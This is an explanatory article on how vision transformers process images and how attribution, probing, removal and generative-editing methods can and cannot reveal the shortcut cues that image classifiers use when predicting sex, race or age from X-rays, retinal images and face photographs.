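# Explaining vision transformer predictions: what attribution and probing methods can and cannot reveal about shortcut features

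## What is a shortcut, and how does a vision transformer reach a prediction?

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into small squares, turns each square into a list of numbers and mixes these lists layer by layer. A classifier then makes a prediction from one of the resulting lists. Researchers train vision transformers, and the older convolutional networks, to detect disease in medical scans or to sort photographs. They also train both kinds of network to output a person's sex, gender, race or age, and these models are called demographic predictors. Convolutional networks can tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, for example. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* cites psychophysical evidence that ophthalmologists cannot do this above chance level.

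A good score on test images doesn't show which features a prediction depends on. The model may use anatomy, or it may use lighting, a haircut or the make of the camera, which happened to correlate with the label in the training data but may not elsewhere. Methods for finding out include heatmaps laid over the image, experiments that delete parts of it, small classifiers trained on the network's internal activations, and tests that switch off single components. How much these methods can reveal depends on how information moves through the network, so it helps to follow one image through it.

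### From patches to a prediction

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, introduced the vision transformer by applying a language-processing architecture to images with as few changes as possible. The model divides an image into patches. A face photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, divided into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, yields 14 × 14 = 196 patches, each holding 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. A learned linear map turns each patch's values into a vector of fixed length (768 numbers in the "Base" model, 1,024 in the "Large" one), called the patch token. The model then adds a learned position embedding, a vector that marks the patch's place in the grid. It also puts an extra vector, the class token, at the start of the sequence. The class token starts out identical for every image, so whatever it holds about this face at the end must have come from the patches.

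The exchange happens through attention. In every layer each token produces three vectors by multiplication with learned matrices: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. The model compares the query of token *i* with the key of every token *j* and converts the results into weights with the softmax function, which makes them positive and makes them sum to one:

A_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

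Here *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. Token *i* then receives the weighted sum Σ_j A_ij v_j. The queries and keys determine how much a token draws from each of the others, and the values determine what it draws. One such operation is called an attention head. The Base model runs 12 heads in parallel in each of its 12 layers, and the Large model runs 16 in each of its 24 layers. In each layer, another learned matrix combines the heads' outputs.

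After attention, a small two-layer network processes each token separately. Both steps come with a normalisation that rescales the token beforehand and with a residual connection, which adds the result of the step to the token instead of replacing it:

z′ = attention(norm(z)) + z, and then z_next = network(norm(z′)) + z′

A token thus carries a large share of its old content forward alongside whatever attention brings in. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) compared the size of the two contributions in a Base model trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The class token passed mostly along the residual connections through the first half of the network, and the layers added much to it only in the second half. Patch tokens showed the opposite pattern. In the final layer, each patch token still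 resembled its own patch of the input more than any other patch. This partly justifies drawing a token's score at its place in the image, although each token also contains content from elsewhere in the image.

At the end, a classifier takes only the class token as input. In a fine-tuned model, the classifier is a single linear layer that computes a score, called a logit, for each class. A final function then converts the logits into probabilities.

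A convolutional network slides small filters over the image, so each unit in its early layers receives input from only a small neighbourhood, and this area grows gradually with depth. In a vision transformer, any patch can draw on any other from the first layer. Raghu and colleagues found both short-range and image-wide attention heads in the lowest layers of models trained on a very large dataset.

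### Kinds of pretraining

Most people who use a vision transformer for a medical or demographic task start with a model already trained on a large image collection. They replace its classifier, then either continue training the model on their own data or freeze it and train only the new classifier. Dosovitskiy and colleagues pretrained their models with supervision, on images with category labels. When pretrained on ImageNet alone, without strong regularisation, the models scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of comparable size. With 14 to 300 million images, they matched or outperformed them.

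Other training methods need no category labels. DINO trains a network to give matching outputs for different crops of the same picture. CLIP trains an image model and a text model together, so that a picture and its caption end up with similar vectors. Both have medical descendants, and *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) uses two of them, RAD-DINO for radiology and BiomedCLIP, alongside the general-purpose DINOv2. *A foundation model for generalizable disease detection from retinal images* introduced RETFound, a Large vision transformer for the eye. Training hides about 75% of the patches of a retinal image and has the network reconstruct the missing pixels. RETFound was trained on 1.6 million images, according to *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care*. That review hypothesises that reconstruction favours fine local texture over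 the overall scene, but nobody seems to have tested this. Not every classifier built on RETFound takes the class token as its input. The one in *An Ensemble Model for Fundus Images* takes the average of the encoder's output, so a map of the class token's attention would describe a vector that the classifier does not use directly.

Pretraining changes what a model relies on, including shortcuts, even when the architecture stays the same. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised and self-supervised vision transformers on ImageNet and found that they differed substantially in how much their predictions depended on patches outside the object. A finding about a self-supervised model such as DINO is therefore weak evidence about a supervised one, and even weaker evidence about a convolutional network.

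### What makes a cue a shortcut

The usual account of shortcuts comes from Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small fully connected network (not a transformer) to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing when the positions changed, because it had learned to classify by location. It could also have solved the task by using shape, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. These rules cannot be told apart by test score when the test images come from the same source as the training images.

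A shortcut feature is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but stops doing so when the data source or setting changes. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) likewise calls a correlation spurious because it tends to change when real-world data shift. Geirhos and colleagues retell the well-known case of a pneumonia detector whose performance dropped on scans from new hospitals. The convolutional network had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token that technicians place on the patient, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

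The metal token occupies only one part of the image, but other cues extend over all of it. *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026) describes an experiment on transformers with a cue of this second kind. Every training image had a colour tint specific to its class, and the test images had none, so a model that had learned the tint would lose accuracy. Such a cue is difficult to identify with any method that explains a prediction by locating part of the image, because no patch contains more of the cue than any other.

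In the examples of stars and moons and of cows on grass, everybody agrees on what the model should have learned. But Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder", and for some demographic predictors nobody has an intended solution in mind. Ophthalmologists are not trained to recognise sex from a retina, for example, and *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023) describes a search for features that convolutional networks use and human observers do not know.

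This removes most of the reasons researchers give for calling a cue illegitimate. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed the literature and found that very few papers relied on a formal causal definition. Researchers objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, did not generalise, was not one a human would use, or was harmful. For sex in the retina, nobody can say which cues are relevant, and there is no human strategy to compare against. Harm is a reason to object to a use of the predictor, but it does not distinguish one retinal cue from another. That leaves generalisation, so a cue counts as a shortcut if it fails to carry over to other data.

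A drop in accuracy on outside data points to a shortcut only once other explanations have been ruled out. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, trained a sex predictor on images from the UK Biobank, a large British research cohort. They used a Google service that selects the architecture automatically and gives users little insight into the choice. Accuracy was 86.5% on held-out Biobank images and 78.6% on 252 images from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. However, 108 of the Moorfields images showed disease at the fovea, the centre of sharpest vision, and the model was right in 69.4% of those, against 85.4% of the rest. It is more likely that disease obscured a cue that otherwise carried over well than that the model relied on a shortcut. Similarly, success on a second dataset can rule out only shortcuts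 that would be disrupted by the differences between the two datasets.

### What the labels record

A demographic predictor learns to reproduce a label, and what that label records varies between datasets. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2021) describes the labels in the chest X-ray datasets CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR as self-reported racial identity and biological sex. The UK Biobank took its entry for gender from a central registry and some participants later updated it, so the field mixes health-service records with self-report. Korot and colleagues found one validation image for which the genetic sex contradicted the recorded one, and the model's apparent error matched the genetic sex, though a single image is only anecdotal evidence.

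Gender labels in face photograph datasets often come from annotators who looked at the pictures, so they record perceived gender. If the annotators relied on hair and make-up, a model that relies on hair is using one of the cues that determined the label. This is arguably not a malfunction, though the cue may still fail on photographs from another country or decade.

### The attribute as target and as shortcut

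A demographic predictor is a model that predicts an attribute such as sex, race or age, and the question is which cues it relies on. If the model instead predicts something else, such as fluid around the lungs, it is called a task model, and the demographic attribute is itself a possible shortcut.

In *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) used a convolutional network to build two age predictors from the same chest X-rays. They trained the first directly to predict age, and its average error was 6.4 years. For the second, they trained the network to detect fluid, froze it, and fitted a simple age predictor to its last internal layer. Its average error was 11.9 years, compared with 13.6 for always guessing the mean age. The fluid model had picked up some information about age without being trained to predict it, though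 far less than the X-rays contain.

The notion of a shortcut is harder to apply to task models, because the attribute may have a genuine link to the disease. Breast cancer is more common in women, and a model that ignored sex might do worse. Brown and colleagues therefore call an effect of the attribute shortcut learning only if it affects fairness, meaning equal error rates across groups, without considerably improving performance. Geirhos and colleagues base their criterion on transfer to new data rather than fairness, so the two criteria could classify the same model differently.

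### Presence, encoding and reliance

Three questions about a cue are easy to confuse: whether it is in the image, whether the model encodes it (it can be read from the internal activations), and whether the model relies on it (changing this cue alone changes the output).

Suppose a demographic predictor outputs the probability of the label "female" for a face photograph. It has one layer and one attention head, no residual connection, and just three patches. The class token collects the following:

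| Patch | Attention weight | Value vector | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.6 | (0.5, 0) | (0.30, 0) |
| Hair | 0.3 | (4, 0) | (1.20, 0) |
| Background, bright lighting | 0.1 | (0, +10) | (0, +1) |
| Background, dark lighting | 0.1 | (0, −10) | (0, −1) |

The final class token is (1.5, +1) for a bright photograph and (1.5, −1) for a dark one. The classifier uses only the first coordinate, so in both cases the logit is 0.30 + 1.20 + 0 = 1.5 and the probability is 1 / (1 + e^−1.5) = 0.82.

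The model encodes the lighting in the image in the sign of the second coordinate, which separates bright from dark photographs without error. Yet it does not rely on lighting, because changing the lighting leaves the output at 0.82. It does rely on hair. Replacing the hair with hair whose value vector is (0, 0), while keeping the weights the same, lowers the logit to 0.30 and the probability to 0.57. These numbers show reliance, which is a property of the model, but they cannot settle whether hair is a *shortcut*, which depends on how hair and the label occur together in other data.

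Real models show the same gap between encoding a feature and relying on it. Gichoya and colleagues fitted a new output layer to frozen disease detectors for medical scans, found that it could predict race, and concluded that such detectors were likely to use racial cues in their decisions. Glocker and colleagues, working with the same data and a convolutional network (a DenseNet-121), disputed that inference. They give the example of a network that sorts objects by colour, whose features may also allow perfect classification by shape when given a new set of weights, even though shape plays no part in the decision about colour. They argue that the new layer's success is necessary but not sufficient for reliance, and compare it to a diagnostic test with 100% sensitivity and unknown specificity. Askari and Golnari showed that current transformers also encode demographic attributes, which linear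 classifiers could read from the frozen outputs of DINOv2, RAD-DINO and BiomedCLIP. This result does not by itself show whether a diagnosis built on those outputs relies on the attributes.

Brown and colleagues measured the gap by training many versions of their convolutional fluid detector, some on data in which age and disease were correlated and some on data in which they were not. They compared versions that encoded age about equally well, with a read-out error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Error rates differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of patient age in the versions trained on balanced data, and by 47% in those trained on biased data.

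## What do image models rely on when they predict sex, race or age?

To judge whether an explanation of a demographic predictor is right, researchers need independent knowledge of the cues. They can get it by removing a suspected cue from the images, comparing people who do not differ in it, or editing it and running the model again. Most of this work dates from before 2025 and used convolutional networks. It shows which cues the images contain and which of them a network can learn, but it is only indirect evidence about vision transformers.

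### Removing, matching and editing

Cropping or masking removes everything in one part of an image, while filtering can remove a cue that isn't confined to one place, such as fine texture. Researchers can use either approach in two ways. If they alter all the images and train a new model on them, a high score shows that what remains is enough to predict the attribute, but the original model may still have relied on what was removed. If they keep the original model and alter only the test images, a drop in accuracy suggests that the model relied on what was removed. However, part of the drop may occur because the model was not trained on images with alterations such as black rectangles.

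Matching tests whether a model relies on a variable such as body size, without altering the images. Researchers split the test set by size and measure accuracy within each group. A sex predictor that relied only on size would do no better than guessing among people of the same size. Researchers can also predict sex from size alone and compare the accuracy with the image model's. Both checks work only for recorded variables.

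Editing relies on a generator, a network *g* that turns a list of numbers *w* into a picture. To edit a real photograph, researchers search for the list whose picture g(w) comes closest to it. They then change the list to w′ so that, for instance, the hair becomes shorter, and compare the classifier's two outputs:

change in output = f(g(w′)) − f(g(w))

If only the hair has changed, this difference measures the model's reliance on hair. The main dispute about the method is whether anything else changes too.

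Many of the results below are areas under the ROC curve (AUC). For Black patients, the AUC of a race predictor is the probability that a randomly chosen Black patient gets a higher score for "Black" than a randomly chosen patient from the other groups. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### Race in chest X-rays

Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) ran the widest set of removal and matching tests in *Reading Race*, the preprint of Gichoya and colleagues' work on race in medical scans. They trained convolutional networks to predict self-reported race from chest X-rays. A ResNet34 reached AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99 for Black patients on three large collections. A network trained on MIMIC-CXR, from a Boston hospital, also scored 0.97 for Black patients on X-rays from Stanford and from Emory in Atlanta, though its AUC for Asian patients fell from 0.98 in Boston to 0.89 at Emory.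 Cues peculiar to one hospital can't explain why the network still worked at the other two, but practices common to all three could.

Radiologists know of no sign in an X-ray that reliably indicates race, so Banerjee and colleagues tested whether other variables, such as body mass index and disease, could explain the predictions. Body mass index alone predicted race in CheXpert, the Stanford collection, with an AUC of no more than 0.55, and networks trained separately within four weight groups in MIMIC-CXR still reached AUCs between 0.89 and 0.98. The 14 disease labels predicted race with an AUC of 0.61 at best, while a network given only X-rays without any finding reached 0.93 to 0.94. Results were also similar for men and women, and across most age groups. Each check rules out one variable as the whole explanation, but Banerjee and colleagues concede that the checks do not rule out a combination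 of variables.

Bone density was another possible cue for race, because it differs on average between Black and white Americans. The team capped the brightness of every pixel at 60%, which evens out the brightness of bone, and trained a DenseNet-121 on the capped images. Its AUC for Black patients was 0.96 in MIMIC-CXR and 0.94 in CheXpert, so the model did not need the brightest tissue to predict race.

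For the best-known of these tests, they divided each MIMIC-CXR image into nine equal cells and trained new networks. When they blacked out a single cell, the AUC for white patients against all others was 0.90 or 0.91, whichever cell it was. When they did the reverse, keeping one cell and enlarging it to the full size of the image, the AUC depended on its position:

| Row of the grid | Left cell | Middle cell | Right cell |
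|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Middle | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Bottom | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Banerjee and colleagues conclude that no region makes a clear contribution and that in most cases a model does almost as well with one ninth of the image as with the whole. This conclusion is fair for the top row, which shows the neck, shoulders and upper lungs, but not for the bottom row. The removal results alone would not have shown this difference, because a network can compensate for a missing cell if other cells carry the same information.

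A rough calculation shows that the nine cells must largely repeat one another's evidence. Suppose instead that each cell contributed an equal and independent piece of evidence, with normally distributed scores. The whole image's AUC of 0.91 corresponds to a z-score of 1.34, and the z-scores of independent pieces add by their squares. One cell would then have a z-score of 1.34 / √9 = 0.45, an AUC of 0.67, and eight cells would have 1.34 × √(8/9) = 1.26, an AUC of 0.90. The eight-cell figure fits the removal test, but the one-cell figure is far below the 0.87 that a top cell reaches by itself. A diffuse cue would produce this pattern, as would several local cues that all correlate with race.

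The frequency tests support the same conclusion. A Fourier transform breaks an image down into waves, from slow changes of brightness across the chest to fine grain. The team deleted part of this range, turned the rest back into an image and trained a new DenseNet-121. When only the slow waves remained, the AUC stayed high until the image was visibly blurred. When only the fine waves remained, it stayed high even for images that the team's radiologists could not recognise as X-rays. For white patients, a narrow band of coarse detail gave an AUC of 0.86, and a non-overlapping narrow band of much finer detail gave 0.84. A ResNet34 trained on X-rays shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels still reached 0.63 to 0.66. Sixteen grey values cannot capture tissue texture, so a small part of the evidence must lie in how brightness is distributed across the image.

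All these networks were trained on the altered images, so their scores show what information the X-rays contain. To test what a network relies on, the team also took a DenseNet-121 trained on ordinary X-rays and changed only its input. Its AUCs were 0.93 to 0.94 on whole images, 0.85 to 0.87 with the lungs cut out, and 0.68 to 0.74 with only the lungs left. The network thus depended more on the rest of the chest than on the lungs, although both kinds of cut-out look unlike its training images, which may also have lowered the scores. Blurring lowered its AUC to between 0.64 and 0.72 according to the main text and between 0.59 and 0.64 according to the supplement. Both drops are large, yet networks trained on smoothed images did well. The original network may have relied on fine detail that the task does not require, but the two experiments may not have blurred the images equally strongly.

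### Acquisition settings

A cue present in every cell of the image may come from the imaging process rather than the patient's body. X-ray exposure and later processing affect the brightness and contrast of the whole picture, so a network could use them to predict race if these settings differed between groups. Banerjee and colleagues argued that such factors could not be the full explanation, because their models transferred between hospitals and because all patients at the hospitals behind MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert went through the same rooms and procedures.

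Images taken with the same procedure can still differ in their settings. Lotter reported in *Nature Communications* in 2024 that acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest X-rays, in a paper cited by *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026). He also reported that mitigating these factors reduces underdiagnosis bias, the tendency of a disease detector to miss illness more often in some groups than in others. These findings are consistent with the claim that settings are insufficient on their own, but they make it hard to treat the high AUCs as evidence of an unknown anatomical difference. Settings also fit the definition of a shortcut better than anatomy does, since a hospital can change them quickly.

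### Sex, age and insurance in chest X-rays

Sex is the easiest of these attributes to predict. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, trained a DenseNet-121 to predict several yes-or-no attributes. They used MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and a small group of 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure from a hospital in Michigan. The AUCs were as follows:

| Attribute | Michigan | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
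|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Older than about 60 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Body mass index of 30 or more | 0.91 | – | – |
| Black | 0.66 | – | – |
| Insured through Medicaid | – | 0.70 | – |
| Married | – | 0.65 | – |

The authors suggest that the network used breast tissue to predict sex and bone density to predict age. Both explanations are plausible, but the evidence for them comes from heatmaps, so using them to check a heatmap would be circular. Capping the brightness of the bones, as in the race study, would test the bone density explanation independently.

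The figure for race is far below the 0.97 to 0.99 in the other study. In Michigan, the network trained on fewer than 1,000 patients, and only 9% of the patients were Black. A low score can result from too little training data, so it is poor evidence that a cue is absent.

The network predicted from X-rays whether patients had Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes, with an AUC of 0.70. Jabbour and colleagues got the same AUC when they predicted insurance from the patient's recorded age alone, so the network could have reached its score by detecting only age, without any trace of poverty in the image. This doesn't prove that it did, because two different cues can give equal AUCs. Testing the network among patients of the same age would show whether it used anything else. For marriage, age alone gave an AUC of 0.58 and the network 0.65, so at least some of that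 signal must come from something other than age.

They then tested whether a disease detector would exploit these attributes. They trained a DenseNet-121 on data in which the attribute and the disease coincided perfectly, for example with every heart failure patient being female and every other patient male. They tested it on patients among whom the two were unrelated, and compared it with a network trained on balanced data. In the Michigan group, the AUC for heart failure was 0.81 after balanced training and 0.66 after training skewed by sex. For pneumonia, skew by sex lowered the AUC from 0.78 to 0.53 in MIMIC-CXR, close to guessing, and from 0.82 to 0.63 in CheXpert. Skew by age, body mass index, race, insurance and marital status also reduced performance. Real datasets rarely contain such perfect shortcuts, so these results probably overstate what happens in a hospital.

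To reduce this reliance, Jabbour and colleagues first trained the network on a related disease in balanced data, then froze it and trained only the final layer on the skewed data. When the training data were skewed by age, this raised the AUC for heart failure from 0.66 to 0.84. Much of the drop in performance must therefore have come from changes to the earlier layers during skewed training.

### Hair, make-up and skin tone in photographs

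In images of faces, the features a model might rely on are familiar and visible to anyone. In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) investigated why commercial gender classifiers failed so often on dark-skinned women. They collected 1,204 portraits of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. IBM's Watson service, whose architecture is undisclosed, correctly classified 82.5% of the dark-skinned women and more than 98% of every other group.

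Skin tone was the obvious explanation, but editing it in portraits had little effect on the classifier's predictions. Light and dark skin in these portraits differed almost entirely in brightness and hardly at all in hue, so the researchers could lighten or darken a face with a formula instead of a generator. With the simpler of two formulas, the classifier's score (on a scale from 0 to 1) changed by no more than 0.1 for 86.6% of the dark-skinned women. With the more realistic formula, this was true of 76.6%. Lightening corrected the classification of only 5 of 212 women with the simpler formula and 9 with the more realistic one.

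The team had noticed that most of the misclassified women had short hair, so they sorted the women by hair length. The Watson service classified the following shares correctly:

| Hair | Dark-skinned women | Light-skinned women |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 75% | 90% |
| Long | 92% | 99.5% |

Short-haired women were misclassified more often in both groups, which suggests reliance on hair or something correlated with it. Among the dark-skinned women 72% had short hair, compared with 46% of the light-skinned women, so hair length probably explains part of the gap between the groups. It cannot explain the whole gap, because the groups still differ by 15 points among short-haired women and 7.5 points among long-haired women.

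Muthukumar and colleagues also cropped the portraits to the face to remove hair altogether. The Watson service did not allow this, so they trained new classifiers on features from two face-recognition systems. With features from a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, the classifiers were right for 75 to 82% of dark-skinned women and 95 to 98% of light-skinned women, depending on a classifier setting. These results show that a face without hair is enough to predict gender and to reproduce the unequal error rates. They do not show whether the Watson service relied on hair when it was visible, and the table above suggests that it did. The paper's conclusion that information about hair is unimportant therefore goes too far.

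In a last experiment, they searched for the smallest set of pixels that would produce the same prediction on its own from a small convolutional network trained on photographs of celebrities. For women, these pixels were mostly the eyes, cheeks and reddened lips, and for men the nose and forehead. They suspect make-up is the reason, since celebrities wear it more heavily than most people. But pixels that are enough for a prediction on their own may not decide it in the full photograph. If make-up and hair suggest different sexes, the prediction depends on which has the greater effect.

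*Explainability Requires Interactivity* (Kirchler, Graf and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that uses an image generator to mix features of different faces into a photograph and shows the user the classifier's new score. One of the classifiers tested was FairFace, a ResNet34 trained to predict perceived gender. In the first of two photographs, adding make-up moved the score only slightly. Shortening the hair produced a moderately confident "male", even with make-up added. Removing most of the facial hair switched the prediction to "female". In the second photograph, longer hair moved the score towards "female", whereas make-up combined with brighter lighting moved it towards "male". Four types of heatmap for the same photographs were mostly inconclusive, with some emphasis on the eyes, nose and mouth.

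This evidence comes from only two photographs, and the authors chose both the photographs and the edits by hand. Still, hair length outweighed make-up in the one case where the two directly conflicted, and the Watson results by hair length agree with this. An explanation of a gender classifier that highlights the lips and eyes but not the hair is therefore worth checking, at least if the hair is in the picture.

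The same tool gave less clear results for age. Grey hair considerably raised FairFace's estimate of a person's age, as one would expect. Removing glasses did little, and changes in skin tone had no consistent effect. But changing the lighting and the colour of the clothes noticeably altered the estimate in some photographs, though neither has anything to do with a person's age.

### When an edit changes more than the cue

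The second photograph has brighter lighting as well as make-up, so it is impossible to tell which one changed the score. Image generators tend to change features together when those features occur together in their training pictures. Kirchler and colleagues show an automatic "make-up" edit, trained on labelled examples, that also changed face shape and facial hair.

The problem is easy to state in symbols. If an edit changes the intended feature by Δa and a second one by Δb, then for small changes

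change in output ≈ s_a Δa + s_b Δb

where s_a and s_b are the model's sensitivities to the two features. One edit gives one equation with two unknowns. Suppose that shortening the hair also widens the jaw by half a unit, and the score for "female" falls by 2.0. If another edit widens the jaw by a full unit, leaves the hair alone and lowers the score by 1.0, then the jaw accounts for 0.5 of the original fall and the hair for 1.5. This works only if somebody has noticed that the jaw changed.

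One reply is to let a person inspect every edit, which is the main argument for the interactive tool. Inspection does catch gross errors. In the tool's paper, for instance, darkening the skin and hair in one photograph changed a smile classifier's output (a ResNet18) from uncertain to a confident "not smiling", but inspection showed that the eyes had also become larger. The paper acknowledges that users can still see what they expect to see.

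Experts can also measure an editor's side effects. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *RoentMod*, did this for an editor that adds a disease to a healthy chest X-ray in response to a short text. It edits diseases rather than demographic attributes, but it can make unwanted changes in the same way. Two radiologists examined 800 edited X-rays without knowing what the editor was supposed to add. They judged 93% to be realistic, and for six of eight diseases they found the requested disease in 89 to 99% of cases. The team dropped the other two diseases from its later tests. The radiologists also found unrequested enlarged hearts. These appeared in 92% of the images with added fluid in the lungs, which makes medical sense, but also in 35 to 50% of the images for each other disease, most of which would not explain an enlarged heart.

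Cooke and colleagues then ran four disease models on the X-rays before and after editing. Two were DenseNet-121s, one used a large convolutional network, and one, called Ark+, used a Swin transformer, which computes attention within small windows of the image. In all four, adding one disease changed the scores for others, which they take as evidence of shortcuts between diseases. This evidence is weak for enlarged hearts, since the heart was often actually enlarged in the edited image. Comparing the scores with what the radiologists saw makes the evidence stronger for other diseases. But the scores before editing came from real X-rays and the scores after editing came from generated ones, so the differences include any effect of the generator itself. Two of the models tended to predict fluid in the lungs whatever the editor had added, which an artefact of the generator could cause. Running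 the editor with an instruction to add nothing would show how large this effect is.

Whether the rest of the body stayed the same depends on the measure. The team measured the distance between each edited X-ray and its original in the representations of three other networks. In all three, the pair was closer together than X-rays of two different people. In one network, the edited image was also closer to the original than a real later X-ray of the same patient was, but in another it was farther away.

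People inspecting an edited image may also miss the cues a model uses to predict demographic attributes. Models predicted race well from filtered X-rays that radiologists could not recognise as X-rays. An edit to an X-ray could therefore change the cue for race without any radiologist seeing a flaw. Inspection is more useful for photographs, where hair and make-up are visible, although a classifier may react to invisible changes there too.

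Other approaches restrict what the editor can do. Cooke and colleagues describe an editor that changes only the area inside a hand-drawn mask. This suits a local cue but not a diffuse one, which has no outline to draw. They also describe generators with a built-in causal model of how image features arise. These would separate correlated features properly if the causal model were correct and included all the confounders, but nobody has such a model for sex in retinal images or race in chest images. Changing an image by a formula, as in the skin-tone experiment, avoids learned correlations altogether, though few cues are as simple to change as brightness.

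Researchers can also use a generative image editor when they have no hypothesis about which cues a classifier uses. The editor finds features that change the classifier's output and produces versions of each image with more and less of one feature. A panel of experts then tries to interpret the changes. The panel should include people who know how social conditions affect health, because a visible difference between groups may reflect treatment or living conditions. This method can suggest a cue nobody had thought of, but the panel's interpretation remains a hypothesis until somebody tests it.

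The cues that researchers identify may explain only part of a model's prediction. In *Discovering mechanisms underlying medical AI prediction of protected attributes*, Gadgil, DeGrave and colleagues (2024) studied classifiers that predicted a person's sex from close-up images of skin lesions with an AUC of about 0.78. They used explanation methods to identify several signals and estimated how much each contributed. Together the signals accounted for about 44% of the classifiers' performance, leaving more than half unexplained even after a deliberate search. A short list of confirmed cues should therefore not be treated as a complete explanation.

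### Do transformers take shortcuts more readily?

Apart from Ark+, every model named so far whose architecture is known was convolutional. The findings may be harder to apply to vision transformers, because there is some evidence that the two kinds of network pick up different cues. In the student abstract *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) compared convolutional networks, vision transformers and fully connected networks on four standard image datasets. They placed a white square of 4 × 4 pixels in every training image, in a different position for each class. They measured reliance on the squares as the difference in accuracy between test images with them and test images without them.

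All the networks did almost perfectly with the squares and much worse without them. The drop was largest for vision transformers and smallest for convolutional networks, with fully connected networks in between. High learning rates made it larger, so some of the apparent difference between architectures may depend on how they were trained.

The abstract contradicts itself on the role of position embeddings. Its summary singles out transformers without them as making almost no use of the real content of the images. Its results section reports that transformers with position embeddings relied most on the squares, and that those without were much closer to convolutional networks. The second version makes more sense for this cue, because a transformer without position embeddings treats the patches as an unordered collection, so it has difficulty distinguishing a white square at the top left from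 one at the bottom right.

If that is correct, the experiment's design favours the transformer's shortcut. The class depends on the square's position, and a vision transformer receives position information explicitly, while a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere and often averages over positions before it classifies. The ranking might be different for a cue that isn't defined by position, such as exposure or skin texture.

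*RoentMod*, by contrast, describes the Swin transformer as having the weakest shortcuts of the four models it compared, although adding a lung mass still raised the transformer's scores for every other disease by 20 to 58 percentile points. But the four models also differed in their training data and image resolution, so the architecture may have had little to do with the result. Pretraining also matters, as the differences between supervised and self-supervised vision transformers on ImageNet showed. Neither comparison involved sex, race or age, and it is still unknown whether a transformer would rely more than a convolutional network on hair length or the exposure of an X-ray.

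## Do attention maps show what a prediction rests on?

Cropping, matching and most editing experiments start from a suspected cue. Making an attention map requires only a trained vision transformer and one image, so people often use these maps to look for cues they have not thought of. The weights in the map come from inside the model, but researchers were arguing about whether attention weights show what a prediction rests on even before vision transformers existed.

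### From attention weights to a heatmap

The classifier uses the class token from the last layer, so the simplest map shows the class token's attention weights for the patches in that layer. Researchers usually average these weights over all heads, arrange the 196 averages in a 14 × 14 grid and enlarge the grid to the size of the image. Some transformers, such as Swin, have no class token. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) maps these models by averaging the attention that each patch gets from all the others.

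A last-layer attention map leaves out what happened in earlier layers. By the last layer, the token at the cheek also contains content from other patches, perhaps including the hair, but the map still places all of that token's attention weight at the cheek.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input. Rollout assumes that attention and the residual connection contribute equally to each token in every layer. It mixes each layer's head-averaged attention matrix A half and half with the identity matrix I, then multiplies the results through the layers:

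Â_l = 0.5 A_l + 0.5 I

R = Â_L · … · Â_2 · Â_1

The map is the row of R that belongs to the class token. For a small example, take a model with two layers and only two patches, face and hair, and the following attention weights:

| Layer and token | Weight on class token | Weight on face | Weight on hair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, class token | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Layer 1, face | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
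| Layer 1, hair | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Layer 2, class token | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The last-layer map gives the face 0.8 and the hair 0.2. For rollout, the class token's row in layer 2 becomes (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) after mixing. The three rows of layer 1 become (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), (0, 0.6, 0.4) and (0, 0, 1). Multiplying gives:

- face: 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.365
- hair: 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.385

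The remaining 0.25 belongs to the class token's starting vector, which is the same for every image. Hair now has a slightly larger share than the face, because much of the face token's content came from the hair in the first layer.

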